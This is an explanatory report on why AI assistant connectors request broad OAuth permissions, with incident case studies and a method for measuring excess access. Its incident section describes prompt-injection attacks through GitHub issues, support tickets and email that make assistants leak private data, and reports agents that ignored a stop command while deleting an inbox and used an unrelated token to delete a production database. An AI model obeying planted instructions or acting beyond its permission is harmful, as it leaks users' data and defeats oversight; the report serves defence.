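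A connector that uses a repository administrator's token can get around the protection rules. By default, GitHub's classic protection rules don't apply to administrators, and the `repo` scope covers repository settings, so the connector could also remove the protection. A GitHub App needs a separate "Administration" permission to change those rules, and Anthropic's lists don't include it. A company can also make GitHub hold each deployment until a person approves it, and Claude's app in Slack cannot give that approval.

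## Why the requests include write and delete rights

A connector that summarizes mail or explains code doesn't need write access, yet many of the requests above include it. Sometimes the provider offers no narrower scope, but in other cases the developer could have chosen one and didn't. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the requested access was avoidable in nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors. For each, they collected the scopes it requested and the tools it offered, then computed the smallest set of existing scopes that would let those tools run. The table counts the operations that each set of scopes allows.

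| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: needed | Claude: requested | Claude: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their tools needed. In total, they could have avoided 84 of the 289 operations (29%) by requesting scopes that the providers already offered. The full excess was larger, because the other 205 include operations that no tool used but that came bundled in a necessary scope. The figures date from December 2025, and both companies have changed their connectors since.

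### Scopes describe operations, not tasks

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth is a poor fit for assistants because a scope names a kind of operation but not its details. Suppose a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the assistant may make transfers, and the user must agree or abandon the task. The bank isn't told that the user wants only one transfer, of $100, to Bob. In a simulation, Sharma and colleagues changed details such as the amount or the recipient, and a scope check allowed every altered call. That result is true almost by definition, but it shows what a prompt injection could do within an approved scope.

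The PAuth paper argues that finer scopes would not solve this. A bank could offer "transfers up to $500", but it would need a separate scope for each combination of amount, recipient and account. Some values don't exist when the user consents, as in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The paper's proposed replacement, PAuth, has the bank check each call against the task the user wrote.

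Email has the same problem. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) describes an Uber feature that extracts itineraries from flight confirmations. It has to request access to all of a user's messages because Gmail offers no narrower scope that fits. To see how much data such apps need, Li and colleagues had 18 computer science students write filters for several common tasks, then ran the filters on the researchers' own data. On average, the filters removed 96% of the emails and 97% of the calendar events before anything reached the app.

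This argument explains why a connector can reach a whole mailbox when the task concerns one supplier, but not why it can delete the mail, since a provider can separate reading from writing without knowing anything about the task. Google and Microsoft mostly do. Where a provider offers no narrower scope, that alone explains the write access. For example, a GitHub OAuth app cannot read private code without permission to change it, and no Gmail scope allows drafting without sending.

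Developers often have no choice about which scope to request. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined 23,852 operations in Google's published interfaces. For 46% of them, Google accepts more than one scope and lets the developer choose. Nearly all the others accept exactly one, so the developer must request it or drop the feature. The 46% overstates how much choice developers have, because alternative scopes often differ only in name. Of the 8,952 pairs of scopes that Xu compared, 5,879 allowed exactly the same operations.

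Offering developers more specific permissions doesn't guarantee that they will request only narrow access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined apps for Microsoft 365, where developers can choose from more than 300 permissions. Of more than 8,000 apps, only 1,069 disclosed both a description and their permissions. Many requested organisation-wide access, such as reading and writing the whole staff directory, with no clear link to their purpose. The study looked for apps whose permissions were unusual among similar apps, so it would miss excessive requests that were common across a category. It also covered business apps in general, and AI connectors may differ.

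Provider catalogues therefore explain most of the unneeded data a connector can read. They also explain write access in a few places, such as GitHub's OAuth apps, but they cannot explain the 84 avoidable operations in the table.

### One approval for every tool

According to Zhu and colleagues, people usually approve a predefined set of permissions once, when they connect a service to ChatGPT or Claude. That set has to cover every tool the connector offers. If eight tools read mail and a ninth deletes it, someone who will only search mail still has to approve deletion.

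Zoom is an example from outside AI. According to Li and colleagues, users must give Zoom full read and write access to Google Calendar at installation, although it needs write access only when they create a calendar event through Zoom. Google has read-only calendar scopes, so Zoom could in principle start with one and request write access later.

Most apps could ask the user for access when they need it. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps that use Google data. Seven needed the data only during set-up, 36 when the user did something in the app, and 19 on a schedule. In the first two groups, 43 apps in all, the user is present when the app needs access and could answer a request then. The user is also present when an assistant works in a live chat, but not when it sorts mail overnight.

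One registration with the provider may also serve several products, as the Claude GitHub App appears to. A person who wants only one of those products then has to approve the permissions for all of them. Microsoft also lets a single approval cover several linked apps.

A single approval explains why a grant exceeds one person's task, but not why it includes permissions that none of the connector's tools needs. The most likely reason for those is that the developer was planning more tools. When Zhu and colleagues examined ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors, the interface advertised read-only functions, but the scopes allowed changing and deleting emails and events. OpenAI has since added write actions to its Google apps. This is consistent with OpenAI having requested the permissions early, but an oversight or a registration shared with another product could also explain the extra permissions.

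Google's *Data Portability API user data and developer policy* tells developers not to "future proof" their access by requesting data for features they have not built. Google's general policy for all its interfaces contained the same ban in 2022. Such a specific rule suggests that some developers do request access in advance.

### The cost of asking twice

A developer who requests read access first and write access later has to show the user a second consent screen. Model Context Protocol's rules warn that requesting missing scopes one at a time makes the user approve several requests for a single operation. Its security guidance recommends adding related scopes to each request, which reduces the number of approvals but makes each grant broader. Neither document reports how many users give up at a second consent screen.

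In the available survey evidence, which covers only the first permission screen, people were more reluctant to grant broad requests than narrow ones. Li and colleagues showed 100 people in the United States either the usual broad request or a narrow one from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. For Zoom, 42.5% said they were unlikely to grant the broad request, compared with 12.0% for the narrow one. With the narrow request, this share was 56% lower for Uber and 78% lower for Notability. The survey didn't compare one screen with two, and participants had no real work waiting on their answer, so a second prompt may still deter more people than these figures suggest.

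There is firmer evidence that asking for consent a second time can break work in progress. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test at WunderGraph, which makes software for connecting applications. Each tool in the test had its own scope, and the client was the official example from MCP's TypeScript toolkit.

1. The client connected with `employees:read` and read a list of employees.
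2. It tried to update a record, and the server replied that this needed `employees:write`.
3. The client requested only `employees:write`, so its new token no longer allowed reading.
4. The next read failed. The client requested `employees:read` again and lost the right to write.

The browser opened for approval in an endless loop. WunderGraph added a setting that makes the server repeat the scopes the client already has, so the client requests them all together. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, clients should add new scopes to those they have already requested, which removes the cause of the loop in software that follows the revision.

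Other obstacles come from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), developers had no guidance in February on how to define scopes for individual tools or request them when needed. Servers were also moving towards opening the reply to a tool call immediately, after which it may be too late to send the error that triggers a request for another scope. A developer's forum post, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, points out that OpenAI's instructions for building apps described this step differently from MCP's rules.

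Support for requesting scopes incrementally is improving. Microsoft (2026) announced in March that MCP's C# toolkit could do this. At the start of 2026, avoiding a second consent prompt was a fair reason to request broad permissions for a live chat, but it is a weaker reason now. It still holds for scheduled work, because a job that stops overnight for lack of a scope can't continue until someone wakes up.

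### Defaults that request everything

Some requests are broad because nobody chose the scopes. Under MCP's fallback rule, if a connector's server doesn't specify scopes when it first rejects a request, the assistant's software requests every scope on the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. If the server has no published list, the software omits scopes from its request. The rule applies only to the token for the connector's server, not to any separate token for the provider.

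Model Context Protocol (2025) already had the fallback in its November 2025 revision. A server's list of scopes is meant to be minimal, but a server that lists every scope will still work. *Advertised Connected Apps scopes are not valid*, a post on a developer forum, describes a server whose list included a scope called `full_access` and a Claude custom connector that requested all the scopes on that list.

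Codex adopted the fallback in March 2026. Until then, it usually requested no scopes unless the user had set some. Since *use scopes_supported for OAuth when present on MCP servers* (jgershen-oai, 2026), it requests every scope the server lists when the user has set none. The stated reasons were that servers that followed the MCP rules were hard to use with Codex, and that the change matched the protocol.

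In that change, scopes set by the user take priority over the server's list. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes the opposite order, in which Codex uses the server's list and turns to the configured scopes only if the server provides no list. Anyone who sets a narrow scope in the configuration file should check what Codex requests at login.

An AI client can also request too many permissions because it reads the wrong list of scopes. A large platform's authorization server may publish a long list covering all the platform's functions, while the connector's server publishes a short one. According to an issue in GitLab's public tracker, MCP clients, including Claude Desktop, wrongly requested every scope on the long list. People noticed because the connection failed. If GitLab's server had accepted the request, users would have seen a far broader consent screen and might have approved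 it.

Claude Tag, which works in Slack, also has a broad default. An administrator can connect it to Google data through a service account and enter the scopes in an optional field. If the field is empty, the connector requests `cloud-platform`, according to Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail*. Rust Digger, which reproduces Google's scope list, describes that scope as "See, edit, configure, and delete your Google Cloud data". It is not one of the Gmail and Drive scopes described earlier, so an administrator who wants Claude to read documents but leaves the field empty may get a token that grants unneeded access to Google Cloud, where companies run servers and databases, and still lacks the scope needed for Drive.

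The damage is limited because the service account can do only what its own rights in Google allow, and because an administrator must list the scope in Google's settings before the account can act for a user in Gmail or Drive. But Google refuses the whole token if any requested scope is missing from that list. An administrator can fix this error by shortening the request or lengthening the list, but lengthening the list leaves the broad request in place. Signing in with a Google account instead offers no choice of scopes.

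Defaults fully explain cases like these, where a developer or administrator left something blank, but explain little about the large mail and file connectors, because their vendors publish explicit lists of scopes that somebody must have chosen.

### Does the defence of the fallback hold?

Model Context Protocol's security guidance defends requesting every scope a server lists. An assistant that can connect to any server lacks specialist knowledge of each one, so it cannot judge which scopes matter. If it requests them all, the authorization server and the user can decide during consent which ones to grant. The guidance describes this as compatible with least privilege.

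The same guidance lists six common mistakes:

- publishing every possible scope in `scopes_supported`
- using catch-all scopes such as `*`, `all` or `full-access`
- bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts
- returning the entire catalogue of scopes whenever one is missing
- changing what a scope means without a new version
- relying on the scopes in a token without further checks on the server

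If a server makes the first mistake and publishes all its scopes, a client using the fallback requests them all. The guidance describes an attack in which somebody steals the resulting token and gains access to files, databases and administrative functions at once.

The defence therefore depends on which scopes the server publishes and which of them the user can refuse. For example, a mail server might offer separate scopes for reading, drafting, sending and deleting to a user who only wants summaries.

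| The server publishes | User can reject individual scopes | User must accept or refuse everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Reading | Reading |
| All four scopes | Reading, if the user rejects the rest | All four, or no connection |

The fallback does no harm on either kind of screen if the list is short. With a full list, it works only if the user can reject scopes one by one and does so. On an all-or-nothing screen, the user cannot edit the request, even though they know the task. OAuth lets the authorization server grant less than the client requested, so the server could withhold deletion rights from everyone as a matter of policy. But it has no information about each user's task, so it couldn't withhold those rights specifically from a user who only wants summaries.

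All-or-nothing permission screens are common enough to matter. Atlassian's Drive connection, for example, made users accept all eight permissions or go without the connection. Users seem able to judge a request when it is clear. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 91% to 97% of respondents, depending on the app, understood that the broad requests gave the apps full access to their data. Those who objected could not grant access to only part of it, such as their travel emails.

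The claim that the client cannot judge holds for a general assistant connecting to an unknown server, but a company that sets up a client for a single purpose knows which scopes it needs. In May, *Add ScopeSelectorDelegate to enhance OAuth options for scope filtering* (halllo, 2026) proposed a way for clients to request only some of the advertised scopes, and Model Context Protocol's *Delegate ScopeSelectorDelegate* documents it for the C# toolkit. The server's developer knows even more, and can avoid the fallback by listing the needed scopes in the first rejection.

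### When the task needs to write

Some of the broad permissions are necessary, because a connector that drafts replies, books meetings or pushes code needs write access. Three of the nine connectors in the table at the start of this section requested exactly the permissions their tools needed: Claude's for Gmail and Google Calendar, and ChatGPT's for Google file storage.

Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* gives the example of an app that can justify requesting full access to calendars because it shows the user's calendar on a scheduling screen, lets the user manage it there and copies the changes back to Google. An assistant could give the same reason if it had the same functions, but not if it only answered questions such as "When am I free on Thursday?"

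Developers sometimes describe a design choice as a requirement. Moodle, an online learning platform, can connect to Google Drive. A person going through Google's review wrote in Moodle's public tracker that Google had offered to waive a costly security assessment if Moodle requested `drive.file` instead of the broader `drive` scope. The person said that Moodle requires the broader scope, then asked whether someone could rewrite the integration to work without it. Anyone reviewing a connector that "needs" write access should ask which feature would stop working without it, and whether the user could pick the files instead.

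### Pressure towards narrower requests

Google's review is the strongest documented pressure on developers to request less access. Google says it takes two to three business days to verify an app's name and branding, and ten to verify its use of "sensitive" scopes. Verifying "restricted" scopes, which give wide access to user data, can take several weeks.

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires developers who request restricted scopes to explain why narrower ones would not be enough. They must also submit a video that shows the consent process and the feature that uses each sensitive or restricted scope, which makes it hard to justify a scope for a feature that doesn't exist yet. If the app can reach the data through a server, as an online assistant normally does, a Google-approved outside assessor must examine its security at least every 12 months.

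The categories depend more on how much data an app can see than on what it can do. Nango, which sells software for building integrations, lists reading mail and most Drive scopes as restricted, and sending mail and most calendar scopes as merely sensitive. `drive.file` is in neither category, although it allows deletion. So developers have good reason to replace `drive` with `drive.file`, but much less reason to choose `gmail.readonly` over `gmail.modify`, because both Gmail scopes are restricted and lead to the same assessment.

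The review can encourage developers to request broader access at the start, because Google warns that adding a restricted scope later may require a new assessment. A developer who expects to add a "move to trash" tool saves time by including the scope now. The ban on future-proofing and the demonstration video discourage this, but an existing feature that makes light use of the scope may satisfy the reviewers.

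It is hard to tell how well Google's review works. Li and colleagues judged that 50 of their 62 Google apps requested more access than they needed. But they inferred those needs from each app's description, and they counted access as excessive even where Google offered no narrower scope. ChatGPT's Gmail connector is a clearer failure of the review. In December 2025 it requested scopes for changing mail, although its tools only read mail. An app offered to the public with those scopes has to go through Google's review.

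Google does not require the review for apps that only their developer and a few acquaintances use, apps still in testing, or apps that a company builds for its own staff. A company that writes its own Drive connector can therefore request `drive` without explaining to Google why `drive.readonly` would not be enough, and any objection has to come from the company's own administrators.

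## What excess access has led to

Misuse of a connector's access can come from a thief with a stolen token, an outsider who plants instructions in text the model reads, the assistant's mistakes, or a fault in the connector. Removing write permissions helps against some of these, but in the largest theft described below, the attackers needed only read access.

### Thieves with stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and can link to mailboxes and to customer records in Salesforce. The law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that between March and June 2025 intruders got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, and stole the OAuth tokens for those links. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export Salesforce data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google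 knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* attributed this scale to a single token stolen from Salesloft, which gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's own report, concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August they also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Within each company, they could reach only the Workspace accounts that someone had connected to Drift.

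One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next days listing record types, counting records and checking how much a program could query. On 17 August the thief started a bulk export at 11:11:56, had the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which work much like access tokens. It found no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

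Drift's permission to read support cases was the one that mattered. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, and it is hard to see why that required access to the text of every past case.

A 2026 theft involved an AI product much more like the connectors described so far. Context.ai's Office Suite let AI agents build documents and act in a user's other applications. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google settings apparently let an employee grant this access alone. The intruder appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

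According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain keys and passwords. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April and closed it on 16 October. Neither company's statement lists the scopes behind "Allow All" or explains how a token led to control of a whole account, so readers can't tell which permission was decisive.

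A thief can also steal the user's session with the assistant rather than a token. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun locking people out of accounts that malware had compromised in this way. The thief works through the assistant, so any tools the organisation has blocked stay blocked, but the thief can approve any prompts that ask for the user's permission.

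### Outsiders who plant instructions

The clearest cases of prompt injection through connectors are demonstrations by security researchers. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that an outsider could use a GitHub issue to take control of an assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server and make it leak data from the user's private repositories. The assistant used only access that the user had granted. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the researchers' view that the problem was architectural, not a flaw in the server's code.

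Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, explains why this access was dangerous. An assistant can leak data if it can reach private material, read text from outsiders and send data out. Willison had worried about people combining MCP servers that each had one of these abilities, but GitHub's server had all three on its own.

In August 2025 GitHub added a partial remedy that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan should stop an assistant from publishing a recognisable key, but it would probably miss a confidential product plan, which contains nothing that looks like a key.

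A support desk has the same weakness, since anyone can send it a ticket. Willison (2025) also describes a proof-of-concept attack by the security company Cato against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an assistant to work on the ticket. The assistant then acts with the employee's rights, so it can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or alter internal records.

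Mailboxes are exposed too, because strangers can send email to them. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack on Microsoft's office assistant, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

### The assistant's own mistakes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox. She described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). It ignored repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to end the program on the computer running it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

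It is unclear how much damage the agent did. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's headline says only that it "tried to".

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's explanation is that the inbox was probably too large. When a long session fills the model's working memory, the agent's software compresses the earlier conversation, and in this case the instruction to ask first was lost. An instruction typed into a conversation is therefore weaker than an approval rule in the software's settings, because it works only while it remains in the model's working memory.

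The deletion of a company's database two months later is better documented. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. A coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it hit a credential problem. It searched the code, found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. That one call removed the production database and the backups stored with it, and the disruption lasted 30 hours, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware reported that the company later got its data back.

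PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token allowed every operation in Railway's interface, including deleting production data. Because the agent ran a command that called Railway directly, it could do anything a thief with the token could do (U ∩ S).

Railway's design made the mistake worse. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that deletions made on the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

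People had made the same error without AI. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April with the same command. A Railway employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and the count can't be converted to a failure rate without knowing how many agents ran safely. Still, it suggests that the Yue and PocketOS incidents were not isolated.

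### Faults in the connector

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. A bug, apparently present from the start, could let the server's users see data from other organisations, though no outsider had broken in. Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline, then notified potentially affected customers on 16 June, according to UpGuard. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) puts the number at about 1,000 customers and lists tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

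The exposure covered only information that the server's users had permission to access, so the accounts with the widest access put the most information at risk.

A fault can also let an attacker in. Airbyte copies data between business systems and stores the credentials its customers use for those systems. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, blames two weaknesses for an attack on 16 November. One of Airbyte's MCP servers had insufficient security controls, and a tool for building data links could reach the company's internal network. Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read stored credentials or could not rule it out for about 20% of its cloud customers.

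The attacker also gained the ability to publish Airbyte's software. On 25 November they replaced about ten software images (ready-to-run packages) with versions that could send credentials to an outside server. This write access led to more victims among people who installed the tampered packages, in addition to those already exposed through read access. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones.

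### Would narrower access have prevented the harm?

The answers in this table are judgements from the published facts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with different permissions.

| Case | Read-only grant | Grant limited to chosen items | Approval prompt in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift theft | No, the thieves only needed to read | Partly, with fewer records to steal | No, they called Salesforce directly |
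| Context.ai and Vercel | Unclear, because the scopes are unknown | Probably | No, the thief had the token |
| GitHub MCP finding | Yes, unless another tool could send data out | Yes, if it left out private repositories | Yes, if the user checked each action |
| Yue's inbox | Yes | Partly, with less mail to delete | Yes, if the software enforced it |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes, but the token could not have managed domains | Yes, if it left out the production database | Only if it covered every command the agent ran |
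| Asana exposure | No | Partly, with fewer projects at risk | No, the affected company would not have seen it |

Read-only access would have prevented both deletions, but it would not have protected the Drift or Asana victims, because read access is enough to leak data.

Read access to one system can also give a thief write access to another. The Drift thieves searched support cases for keys because a working key gives its holder whatever rights it carries in another system. A mailbox carries a similar risk, since many services send password-reset links by email. A thief with `gmail.readonly` may be able to open such a link and take over an account that has no second login check. It is unknown whether anything like this happened at Vercel.

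A read-only grant helps against planted instructions only if the assistant has no other way to send data out. In the GitHub case, read-only mode would have removed the server's own tools for publishing. But if the same user had also connected a mailbox with permission to send, the assistant could still have read the private repository through the GitHub connector and emailed its contents through the mailbox. Even a tool that only fetches web pages may be enough, because the address it requests can contain data. A reviewer who approves connectors one at a time can therefore miss a dangerous combination.

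Limiting the grant to chosen items would have helped at least somewhat in every case. It protects against theft and faults as well as mistakes, because data outside the grant stays out of reach. But it weakens search, as `drive.file` does, and protects less if people choose items carelessly. A Drift link limited to support cases would still have exposed the 104 tokens.

Approval prompts help only when the harmful action passes through the assistant and a person reads the request. DevClass reported that the researchers in the GitHub case suspected many users choose "always allow". Prompts also tend to cover writing more than reading, so an assistant may have gathered private data before anyone sees a prompt.

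The simplest protection against the PocketOS deletion would have been a delay before deletion became final. A delay wouldn't have narrowed the token's permissions, but it would also have helped the customer who made the same mistake by hand. It lets a provider restore deleted files, but leaks have no equivalent protection because the provider can't take back data that a thief has copied.

### How misuse shows in logs

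A thief who uses the provider's token leaves traces at the provider but not in the assistant's history. Larsen and colleagues advise Drift customers to check Salesforce's logs for queries by the Drift connection's user and for logins from Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They also list the names the thieves' programs gave when connecting, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

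In Cloudflare's case, another sign was that the thief requested a list of every record type one second after first logging in. A chat agent would have little reason to do this repeatedly. The export came more than four days later, so an alert on the early queries might have prevented it. The thief deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

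The first warning may come from the vendor and may be vague. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). An administrator who receives an unexplained request to reconnect should check the logs first. Vercel's bulletin was more useful because it gave the identifier of Context.ai's Google app, so other companies could search for employees who had approved it.

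Prompt injection is harder to spot because the calls come from the connector's usual server with a valid token, and each may look normal. The order of the calls stands out. The assistant reads something a stranger wrote, opens private material unrelated to the user's question, and then writes somewhere the stranger can see. To recognise that pattern, an investigator needs the user's request and the assistant's tool calls as well as the provider's log.

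An assistant's mistake may appear as a burst of deletions from a familiar address, and South warned that the log may not distinguish them from the user's own. At PocketOS, a single call did the damage, so there was no burst to notice.

When the connector is at fault, the victim's logs may show nothing wrong, since another customer's session made the request. Asana offered affected companies a form to request a list of users whose data others might have read. Airbyte's timeline describes the attacker's first hours of probing as "Regular user behavior". Staff escalated the attack as a security incident more than four hours after the attacker first accessed credentials. Airbyte told affected customers to check the logs of every system whose credentials it had stored, from 16 November until the day they replaced those credentials.

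## How to test whether a connector holds more than it needs

PocketOS had a token for managing web domains that could also delete its database. Comparing the token's permissions with its purpose would have revealed the problem before an agent found it. The same test for a connector compares the methods it can call with the methods it needs. Methods are the individual operations in a provider's programming interface, such as searching messages or moving one to the trash.

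1. List the tools that the connector offers.
2. Map each tool to the provider's methods that it calls.
3. Look up which scopes authorise each method.
4. Compute the smallest set of scopes that covers all those methods.
5. Compare that set with the scopes the connector requests.

### Gathering the lists

The reviewer should get the list of tools from the connector itself, because documentation goes out of date. An MCP server returns its current tools in reply to a `tools/list` request. For Gmail, this request goes to the address in Google's *MCP Reference*. Google's set-up guide for this server lists nine tools, none of which trashes mail. But in its description of one of them, `label_message`, Google directs the model to another tool, `trash_message`, which the guide does not list.

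Mapping tools to methods is usually the hardest step for an outsider, because a tool's name may not match the provider's name for the method, and one tool may call several methods. Zhu and colleagues kept a table that linked each tool to its methods. A reviewer without such a table can ask the vendor, read the source code if it is public, or run each tool in a test account and check the provider's log.

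The third step is easy with Google and Microsoft. Google's *Method* page for trashing a Gmail message lists two scopes, `gmail.modify` and the full-mailbox scope, either of which is enough. According to Xu, Microsoft publishes a single file that links 919 permissions to methods and marks the ones it recommends as least privileged. The step often takes more reading with other providers. Xu also examined 1,263 interface descriptions in a common machine-readable format and found that the relevant field mostly records how a program logs in, not what it may then do.

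Even an official list can mislead. Gmail's method for opening a message also accepts `gmail.metadata`, but Google says that scope covers labels and headers, not the body. A reviewer who worked only from the list would choose it for a tool that summarizes mail, and the tool would be unable to read the message bodies. Running every tool with the computed scopes can catch such errors before the reviewer tells a vendor that those scopes are enough.

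The consent screen shows which permissions the connector requests. An administrator can also install a Microsoft 365 app in a test organisation and read its permissions in the admin portal. Longo and colleagues used an automated program to do this.

Some connectors have no scopes to compare. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on a fixed token or key. Most of the rest apparently let anyone connect. The reviewer has to find out from the provider what a fixed key can do, and it may allow every action, as it did at Railway.

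### Five methods and four scopes

Suppose a Gmail connector has one tool that searches mail and another that saves drafts, and it requests `gmail.modify`. The table shows which of five methods each scope allows.

| Method | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.compose` | `gmail.modify` | Full mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search messages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save a draft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
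| Move a message to the trash | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a message permanently | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Methods allowed** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The two tools would work with `gmail.modify`, with the full-mailbox scope, or with `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` together. The last option allows the fewest methods, three, while the connector's request allows four.

Dividing the second number by the first gives an excess ratio:

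excess ratio = methods the request allows ÷ methods the smallest sufficient set allows

The ratio here is 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The developer could have avoided requesting the method that moves mail to the trash. The connector doesn't need to send mail either, but Gmail bundles sending with drafting. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the developer could not have requested less from this provider, though the connector may still be able to do more than its tools do.

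The test can also reveal a request that is too small. Google's set-up guide for its Gmail server and its guide to all its Workspace servers list the same two Gmail scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, which cover searching, reading and drafting. But four of the Gmail server's nine tools add or remove labels on messages and threads, which requires `gmail.modify`, as does moving mail to the trash. A customer who follows either guide should expect those four tools to fail or to prompt a request for more access. Granting `gmail.modify` would make the other two scopes redundant.

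### The calculation in MiniScope

A reviewer can solve the small example by eye, but Google Calendar has 37 methods and 17 scopes. Zhu and colleagues automated the fourth step in MiniScope, a system that sits between an assistant and the services it uses. (It also asks users to approve missing permissions, which the researchers tested with simulated users.)

MiniScope first arranges a provider's scopes in a hierarchy. Scope A goes below scope B if B allows every method that A allows, plus others. Google Calendar's scopes form a single tree of height five. Dropbox's scopes mostly stand side by side, with none containing another.

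Combining the narrowest scope for each method can grant more access than necessary when a method accepts scopes from different branches of the hierarchy, as 24 of the 37 Calendar methods do. Suppose a connector needs two methods. The narrowest scope for the first also allows two unrelated methods, and the narrowest scope for the second allows two more, so together they allow six. A third scope might allow both needed methods and only two others, four in all, but this approach would miss it because it isn't the narrowest scope for either method.

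MiniScope instead solves an integer program, a problem in which each unknown must be a whole number:

minimise Σ cᵥxᵥ

subject to Σ xᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes v that authorise method i, for every method i that the tools call

with each xᵥ equal to 0 or 1

The variable xᵥ is 1 if scope v is in the chosen set and 0 if it isn't. Its cost, cᵥ, is the number of methods the scope allows. The constraint says that at least one chosen scope must authorise each method, and a broader scope higher in the hierarchy counts. In the Gmail example, with r, c, m and f for the four scopes from left to right, the program is:

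minimise r + 2c + 4m + 5f

subject to r + m + f ≥ 1 (searching) and c + m + f ≥ 1 (drafting)

The solution is r = c = 1, with an objective value of 3. If the connector gained a tool for trashing mail, the extra constraint m + f ≥ 1 would make `gmail.modify` the optimal solution, with an objective value of 4. When a user has already approved some scopes, MiniScope fixes their variables at 1 and finds the smallest addition.

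The program adds up the number of methods each chosen scope allows, so it counts a method twice if two chosen scopes both allow it. Two scopes of six methods each that share five would count as 12 methods, although together they allow only seven. The program would then choose a single scope that allows ten methods over these two.

A more serious problem is that MiniScope's ranking doesn't reflect how much data a scope reaches. Zhu and colleagues found that Calendar's scope for reading public events works with more methods than its scope for reading all events. MiniScope therefore ranks the public-events scope as broader, although the all-events scope reveals private appointments. It would probably likewise rank `drive.file` as broader than `drive.readonly`, although `drive.file` reaches far fewer files.

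Zhu and colleagues designed the program so that others can replace the penalties it assigns to permissions. A company could set a high penalty for sending, sharing, permanent deletion and any scope that reaches every file. Setting penalties also makes the company's priorities explicit, which matters because Xu found that some tasks have no single smallest set of scopes.

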